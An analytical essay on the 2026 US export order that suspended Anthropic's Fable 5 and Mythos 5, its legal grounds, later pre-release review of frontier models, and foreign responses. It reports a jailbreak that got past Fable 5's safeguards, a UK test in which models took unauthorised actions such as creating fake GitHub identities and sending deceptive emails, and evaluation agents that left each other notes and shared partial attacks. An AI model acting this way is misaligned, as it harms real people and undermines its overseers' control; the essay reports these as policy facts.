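Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence to export either model to any destination, or to release it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night.

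On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
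|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, late evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on Lutnick's list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public | A set of US organisations, with talks about adding others |

Published accounts differ on some dates. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates Anthropic's suspension of access to the day after the order. Anthropic announced the suspension on 12 June. Time zones may explain the difference, since 5.21 pm in Washington is 10.21 pm in London. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts the second letter one week after the first, but it came two weeks after. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the day after they ended.

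### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The export rules broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A Canadian programmer in Chicago could therefore use Fable 5 with a green card but not with a temporary work visa. A US citizen in Paris may also have lost access, because the letter covered exports to any destination as well as releases to foreign persons.

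To keep serving permitted users, Anthropic would have had to find out where each one was and whether they were a citizen or permanent resident. An internet address gives a rough location, which users can disguise, and doesn't show citizenship. Individuals would have had to show a passport, a green card or something similar, and Anthropic would have needed a way to stop them sharing their accounts. Business customers would have had to identify their foreign employees and block their access.

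Checking nationality is harder still for products built on the model. A company that runs a legal research service on Fable 5 sends Anthropic requests on behalf of its own customers, whom Anthropic never deals with. Every such company would have had to check its customers' nationality itself. Defence contractors already check the nationality of engineers who handle controlled designs, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

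Anthropic could probably have arranged checks for some large American customers within the 18 days. It negotiated with the government instead, and the second letter made such checks largely unnecessary for Mythos 5. Once Lutnick approved an organisation, its foreign employees could use the model too, so access now depended on a government list of organisations rather than on each user's nationality.

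Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This supports the article's argument because it is a reason to delay release to everyone, whatever their citizenship.

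### The disputed weakness

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the order was a reluctant last resort. In his view, the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety.

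Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. On 30 June the company added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw; its first statement had not mentioned this code. It said every other model it tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

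Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in resuming sales, but the government published no evidence for its more alarming account. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

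The jailbreak is also a poor explanation for cutting off Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen that model's users and given them a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

It is unclear whether officials actually asked Anthropic to act before they issued the order. The company's 12 June statement mentions no such request. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick about this on 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade him to lift the order.

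### The powers Lutnick cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally describes a controlled item by its technical features, as it did with AI chips, and the rule then applies to every exporter.

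An "is informed" letter, like the one that stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, is faster because it takes effect at once. BIS can send it confidentially to one company, but other companies can't tell from it what standard their own products must meet.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The four House members read section 4817 as requiring consultation and public notice before officials identify a technology as emerging, and they asked whether Commerce had followed that process. The government could reply that interim controls are meant for cases too urgent to wait for it.

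The second power comes from a regulation, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries, or support their weapons. Mayer Brown thinks the hacking abilities reported for these models give that concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreigner in the world.

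The government could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a front company in Canada. That is a fair reason to check foreign customers everywhere, but a weaker one for cutting off Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whose identities the company knew and whom it might need to repair the safeguards. BIS also reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so a British hospital would have faced a standard designed for Russian military intelligence.

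The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* limits the rule to technology and source code, and expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

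Both powers cover only items subject to the export regulations, and a deemed export also requires a release. The order's legal basis therefore depends on what Anthropic was said to be exporting.

### Model weights

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. Sending a copy to a data centre abroad would be an ordinary export. Giving a copy to a foreign employee in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export, although Anthropic could argue that weights resemble object code because people cannot read either.

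A control on weights would not have shut down Fable 5, because customers never receive the weights. It would mainly have restricted foreign employees who handle them directly. Rozenshtein warns that this restriction could keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem and, over time, make it hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

Lutnick did not rely on the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce.

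### Dangerous answers

The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that if a model answers a foreign user with working code for a hacking tool on the control list, that answer could count as technology, and sending it could count as an export.

This theory covers a small fraction of what people ask an AI model to do. It could justify making Anthropic block certain answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if the company's filters were unreliable. The factual dispute over the jailbreak therefore affects the legal question too.

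Lutnick's letter does not fit the theory well. It restricted the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a model's future answers do not exist yet. BIS has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

### Remote use

The shutdown affected people who typed a request and read the answer, and the government's case is weakest for this kind of use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016), an inspection or exchange counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable 5 user doesn't see the model's weights or design.

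For years, BIS had taken a narrow view of when remote use counts as an export. According to DeButts (2014), its 2009 opinion said that providing computing power online is not an export as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology in the process. The bureau issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014, and the 2014 opinion covered programs that customers use online without downloading. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

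Commerce could reply that using a model reveals more than using an ordinary program, because a rival can distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which an expert can sometimes do with great effort. The regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes so many questions that it would be a better reason to limit heavy or suspicious use than to bar a student who sends one query.

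If the government persuaded a court that every user receives the model, it would face another problem, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. On that theory, Anthropic had distributed Fable 5 worldwide three days before the order.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would largely close this gap by adding remote access to the activities that Commerce may control under the 2018 Act. According to BillTrack50, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where that use poses a serious national security risk. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. The bill was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the order.

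Two senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. They said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a statement from Sen. McCormick's office, that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. Together with the bureau's own opinions, the pending bill makes the broad reading in Lutnick's letter hard to defend. It does not prove that Commerce lacks the power, since Congress sometimes spells out what an agency could already do.

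The government could have used sanctions law instead. The Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that law forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which could well include a model's answers.

### What courts can review

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires federal agencies to take comments on new rules and weigh the evidence, and it lets courts enforce those requirements. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most decisions under the 2018 export law from those requirements and from the Act's sections on judicial review.

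A company can still argue that officials went beyond the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. But it can't make the usual claim that they acted unreasonably on weak evidence, which would have been the obvious objection to the June order. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold export decisions made under the Act. Remote use might have been an exception, because the dispute is over what "export" means, which judges can decide without second-guessing secret intelligence.

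Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, did bring such a case. The company had used Fable 5 to build and run its product. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court did not rule on the order.

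### A power to block, and who should hold it

Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The letter became public the next day and made the authority look weaker, because in it Lutnick claimed control over both the models and every foreigner's access to them. An order limited to the model weights would have been much easier to defend.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay earlier in June for a power to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic repeated the point on the night of the shutdown, asking for a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

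The June order had few of these protections. Lutnick published no assessment and no test that Anthropic could pass to get the order lifted. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the administration acted out of hostility, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. But without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether the administration would have treated a company it liked the same way.

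In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to anyone, but it still consulted the government about which Glasswing partners should get it.

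## Government review and approval of users, June to December 2026

The export order of 12 June 2026 applied to two models from one company. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a general system for reviewing powerful AI models before their release. Political infighting over how strict and compulsory the system should be had delayed it for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

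### The text of the order

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but the order does not require them to reveal the threshold. The test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing dangerous biological viruses would not qualify.

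Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. A developer that plans to supply its partners on 1 October can give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves. News reports, such as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), often describe the 30 days as ending with public release instead.

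The partners' early access is meant to help them protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Such organisations have few security staff and would be easy to leave off a short list of partners.

The section on testing and early access ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. The order preserves their powers under other laws, including the export law that Lutnick used against Anthropic. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part could not sue on the basis of that statement. But the order names no law that would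 let officials compel a developer to take part, so the review depends on companies' consent.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as part of Trump's record of removing burdens on AI. Staff at IAPS, an AI policy research group, welcomed it as a stronger partnership between government and industry and a foundation for dealing with more capable models later.

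### The GPT-5.6 preview

In late June, before the framework was ready, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The April objection had been to adding users for a model that some organisations already had. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

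The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, refers more vaguely to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean merely that officials saw a list. O'Brien's Associated Press report is closer to the memo. In it, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration would get Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions.

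A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete a working attack on its own.

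The reason for holding back the two smaller versions is less obvious, since OpenAI described the middle version, Terra, as comparable to GPT-5.5 at half the price. But all three versions did much better on a hacking test when given more time to reason, so a comparison of general ability may understate the risk.

OpenAI called its limits voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It agreed to the limits because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. The government had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been risky whatever the law required.

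On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The report came 12 days after the preview began, close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for.

### Gold Eagle and the dispute over who decides

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Government bodies and companies report flaws to it. Its job is to confirm that the flaws are real, stop several teams scanning the same software, rank the most urgent problems and help distribute repairs. It coordinates this work but does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The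 administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day, or how it would protect the data, which could help attackers exploit flaws that had not yet been repaired.

If Gold Eagle speeds up repairs, it should also shorten the time for which officials have a good reason to restrict a model.

Three days after the launch, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the administration was taking control of who could use the newest models. One person said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies. CNBC also cited one person as saying that future limited releases would need explicit government approval of each partner. That would affect Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak.

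A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that companies choose whether to take part in tests or meetings, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The claim about Gold Eagle is doubtful. The order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing who may use a model, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the framework for frontier models as separate. CNBC's source may have confused the two programmes or known of a plan to combine them. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the story as fact in its headline but added no evidence.

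The broader claim that officials had a say in who got access has much better support. Lutnick had approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5 in June, about 100 according to Quartz (2026), and Altman's memo described the same kind of approval for GPT-5.6. The White House denial is hard to accept as an account of the previous five weeks, though it may have been correct about the law in mid-July, because Lutnick had withdrawn the export order and no published rule required either company to ask permission.

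### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it, and companies outside the meetings did not know what was in it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

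The reported contents come from people briefed at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither condition is clearly defined. The June order had left the decision to the NSA's director, based on a secret test, and it is unclear how that test relates to these conditions.

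Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, writes that "employees" seems to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company could lose much of the use of its best model for a month. But the restriction would also address a danger that arises before release. OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, back to May. AI agents evaluating an unreleased OpenAI model began leaving each other notes that month and later shared partial attacks.

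Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. They can learn more about what customers will get from an almost finished model. But reviewing a model this late holds the company up more, because a company that submits an early version can continue its own development and testing during the review.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This helps companies that publish weights and are trying to catch up with the leaders, but some of them told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American framework could hardly have bound their developers.

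Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still unpublished on 13 October, and asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies were nevertheless keen to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

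### Safety controls and approved users

A government can reduce the risk from a dangerous model by requiring safety controls for all users, such as filters that block requests for hacking tools. Alternatively, it can leave the model unchanged and limit who may use it.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July shows why vetting users is not enough. Two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's hacking exercises, according to Nolan. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off key safeguards, so ordinary customers would have faced less risk. But the harm occurred even though the user was well-intentioned and, as a government safety institute,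 would be near the top of any list of trusted users.

Safety controls have the opposite weakness, since a determined user may get around them. That is the main reason for vetting users as well.

The safety agreement that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and the administration was considering giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

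On 3 December the White House added deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor a month before it knows exactly what the auditor will check.

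| Measure | Effect on safety controls | Effect on who may use a model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | Secret government test of hacking ability | Officials may help choose early users |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July | OpenAI tested its own safeguards during the preview | Around 20 companies at first |
| Gold Eagle, July | None directly; it coordinates repairs to other software | Disputed |
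| Framework, August | Secure storage and access logs during the review | Trusted partners, chosen by unpublished criteria |
| Accord, September, with deadlines set in December | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None reported |

An audit under the Accord might establish whether a company's filters work, but it would not help a rural hospital get access to a restricted model or find out why it was refused.

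### How Anthropic released its models in late 2026

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

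The public therefore gets the frontier model with some abilities blocked, and only the less restricted version requires approval. This is much milder rationing than the June shutdown. A small software company can still use Fable 5.2 for most of its programming, though the filters will sometimes block legitimate security work.

It is unclear how far officials take part in vetting applicants for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic was consulting the government about Mythos users in the summer, and the June order provides for companies and officials to choose trusted partners together. But the order describes early access to a new model, which ends when the developer releases it more widely. It does not specify who should approve users of a version that stays restricted indefinitely. Anthropic's programme also goes beyond the order by including biomedical researchers, because the order's test covers only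 hacking.

### Speed and Chinese competition

Officials defended the GPT-5.6 preview as a response to one unusually capable class of model. They wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards before millions of people could use these models, according to the source who spoke to Axios. A delay also gives organisations with early access time to find and repair flaws. OpenAI's delay lasted only 12 days.

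A company that went through the full process could wait longer, because 30 days of government access followed by a 12-day preview would add 42 days. If competitors trailed by nine months, as Epoch AI's figures for downloadable models suggested in May, the company would lose about 15% of its lead. It would lose its whole lead if they trailed by six weeks.

In July the gap between American and Chinese models looked closer to six weeks than to nine months. On 17 July, three weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and beat the American models on at least one independent benchmark. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reported that two earlier security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American models on cybersecurity. Those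 evaluations are directly relevant to whether the models are equally useful to a hacker, which one benchmark does not establish. If attackers can get equivalent tools from China, restricting an American model mostly holds back defenders.

After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", and argued that other countries would not follow American rules. Sacks had earlier defended the June order against Anthropic and blamed Amodei for telling Washington in April that he had in effect created a cyber weapon. He seems to object more to a standing system of restrictions than to that order.

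Investors worried about uncertainty as well as delay. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish", because a company is worth less if the government can hold back its most valuable product. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, the head of an AI subscription service, thought government involvement was important as long as it balanced safety against broad access.

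Axios also found that use of Chinese open models had surged on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. But it attributed the increase to customers trying to cut their AI bills, so the increase is not evidence that American restrictions drove customers away.

### Secrecy and favouritism

It makes sense to keep part of the process secret because companies might "game" the government's benchmarks to avoid regulation, as Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, warned. A developer that knew the questions on the hacking test could train its model to fail them. A published test might also give attackers ideas.

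This does not justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. Publishing the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, or the maximum length of a preview, would not help a model cheat on a hacking test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually wants less regulation, also objected, calling the system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan.

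Adam Conner, vice-president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case against the system in an article for the think tank. He argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because the June export order became an implicit threat to any company that declined a "voluntary" request. OpenAI's acceptance two weeks later fits this argument but does not prove it, because OpenAI had already been showing the government its plans before the order.

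Conner also fears political favouritism. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. It might also demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he argues that under a secret system nobody outside could tell a legitimate restriction from an abuse, and the administration's long dispute with Anthropic gives people grounds for suspicion.

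A list can distort competition without any political motive. Officials know the companies they meet, and most AI companies were not at the White House on 4 August. A bank that gets a new model two weeks early can start checking its systems while its competitors wait. The bank may also start building products, unless the preview's terms allow only security work.

### Criteria, appeals and time limits

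Critics who agree that the government sometimes needs to restrict a model disagree about who should decide and how. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. The act would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Civilian control alone would not guarantee openness, since the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, shut down two models in June without publishing its reasons.

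Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose what they had done, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision. These protections would apply whichever legal power officials used, so officials could not avoid them by switching to export law. Conner describes two bills introduced in Congress by August 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

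OpenAI has suggested matching access to the risk posed by the customer, the user or the task. An ordinary subscriber might get help repairing a program, while a vetted security team could also ask the model to attack a copy of the team's network. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is a simple version of this. It keeps most of a model's abilities available to everyone, but someone still has to decide who gets access to the restricted tier.

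The three approaches differ most in how they treat someone who is refused. The June order gives a developer or would-be partner no right to reasons or a hearing. Under a company's own tiers, the customer depends on that company's review process, although a competitor may approve them. Conner's proposal would let a judge examine the government's decision, but it mainly concerns restrictions on a model, so a hospital left off a list of users would need its own right to appeal. Applicants for radio licences had such a right under the old hearing system, but an appeal as slow as those hearings would be useless for a two-week preview.

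The order limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no date by which a restricted version must become available to everyone. Conner says that restrictions should be temporary but doesn't propose a length. A fixed period is easy to understand but can be extended, as Congress did for years with the supposedly temporary petrol controls of the 1970s. Another option is to require officials to justify a restriction again whenever an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere. Under that rule, officials would have had to review the limits on Mythos 5 in July if tests had shown that Kimi K3 was as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

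## What other governments can do, and what the law allows them

Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Anthropic models before their release in June. A minister told the House of Lords that only a handful of organisations had such access (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute's access did not help British users when the US export order arrived on 12 June. The British government asked Washington for an exemption, but White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, 2026).

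Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. The order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House. When Anthropic began reconnecting users of Mythos 5 on 26 June, it could supply only American organisations. Foreign defenders still benefited when those organisations repaired widely used software, such as browsers, but they could not use the model to check their own systems, such as those holding a national health service's patient records.

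The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not have access to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Attempts to secure access

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release either. Later that month the White House said it wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This policy may explain Anthropic's decision. In October the administration dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing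 of AI models* (2026). Britain's access therefore depended on the goodwill of the companies and the White House.

Britain is also spending £1.6 billion on its own AI industry. Of this, £500 million is for investing in British AI companies and £1.1 billion is for a hardware plan, which includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. The minister told the Lords that the aim was to build technologies other countries cannot do without, which would give Britain bargaining power. This could work, but it would take years.

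Lord Tarassenko proposed that the Alan Turing Institute lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions". A model on that budget might serve public offices well, but it is unlikely to match Mythos at finding software flaws. A group of companies including BAE Systems has announced a more ambitious plan for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI.

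The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier AI needs. India began supporting the start-up Sarvam AI in 2025, before the June order. In April 2026 Britain named Canada, France and Germany as "middle powers" it would work with on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Such cooperation can spread knowledge of how to test a model, but none of these governments can order an American company to supply one.

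### China's restrictions on its own models

Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials feared that Washington might use Mythos against China. They also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China.

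Chinese officials considered stopping foreigners from downloading model weights while letting them use the models online, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The draft rules of 16 October are a milder version of this approach. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

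China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright, including AI that writes and alters malicious code and the core technology of models trained on the state's key sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies, such as AI that helps find software flaws, would need a licence.

China's commerce ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that a Chinese company would be exporting technology if it installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not if it let the customer use the model through an app, a website or a direct software connection (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The American order in June took nearly the opposite approach and stopped remote use.

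The ministry also promised to license open-source releases almost automatically, and would not control technology that is already public. This is a large gap if the aim is to keep capable models from foreigners. But Chinese companies have won customers abroad with cheap, downloadable models, and stricter rules would put that business at risk.

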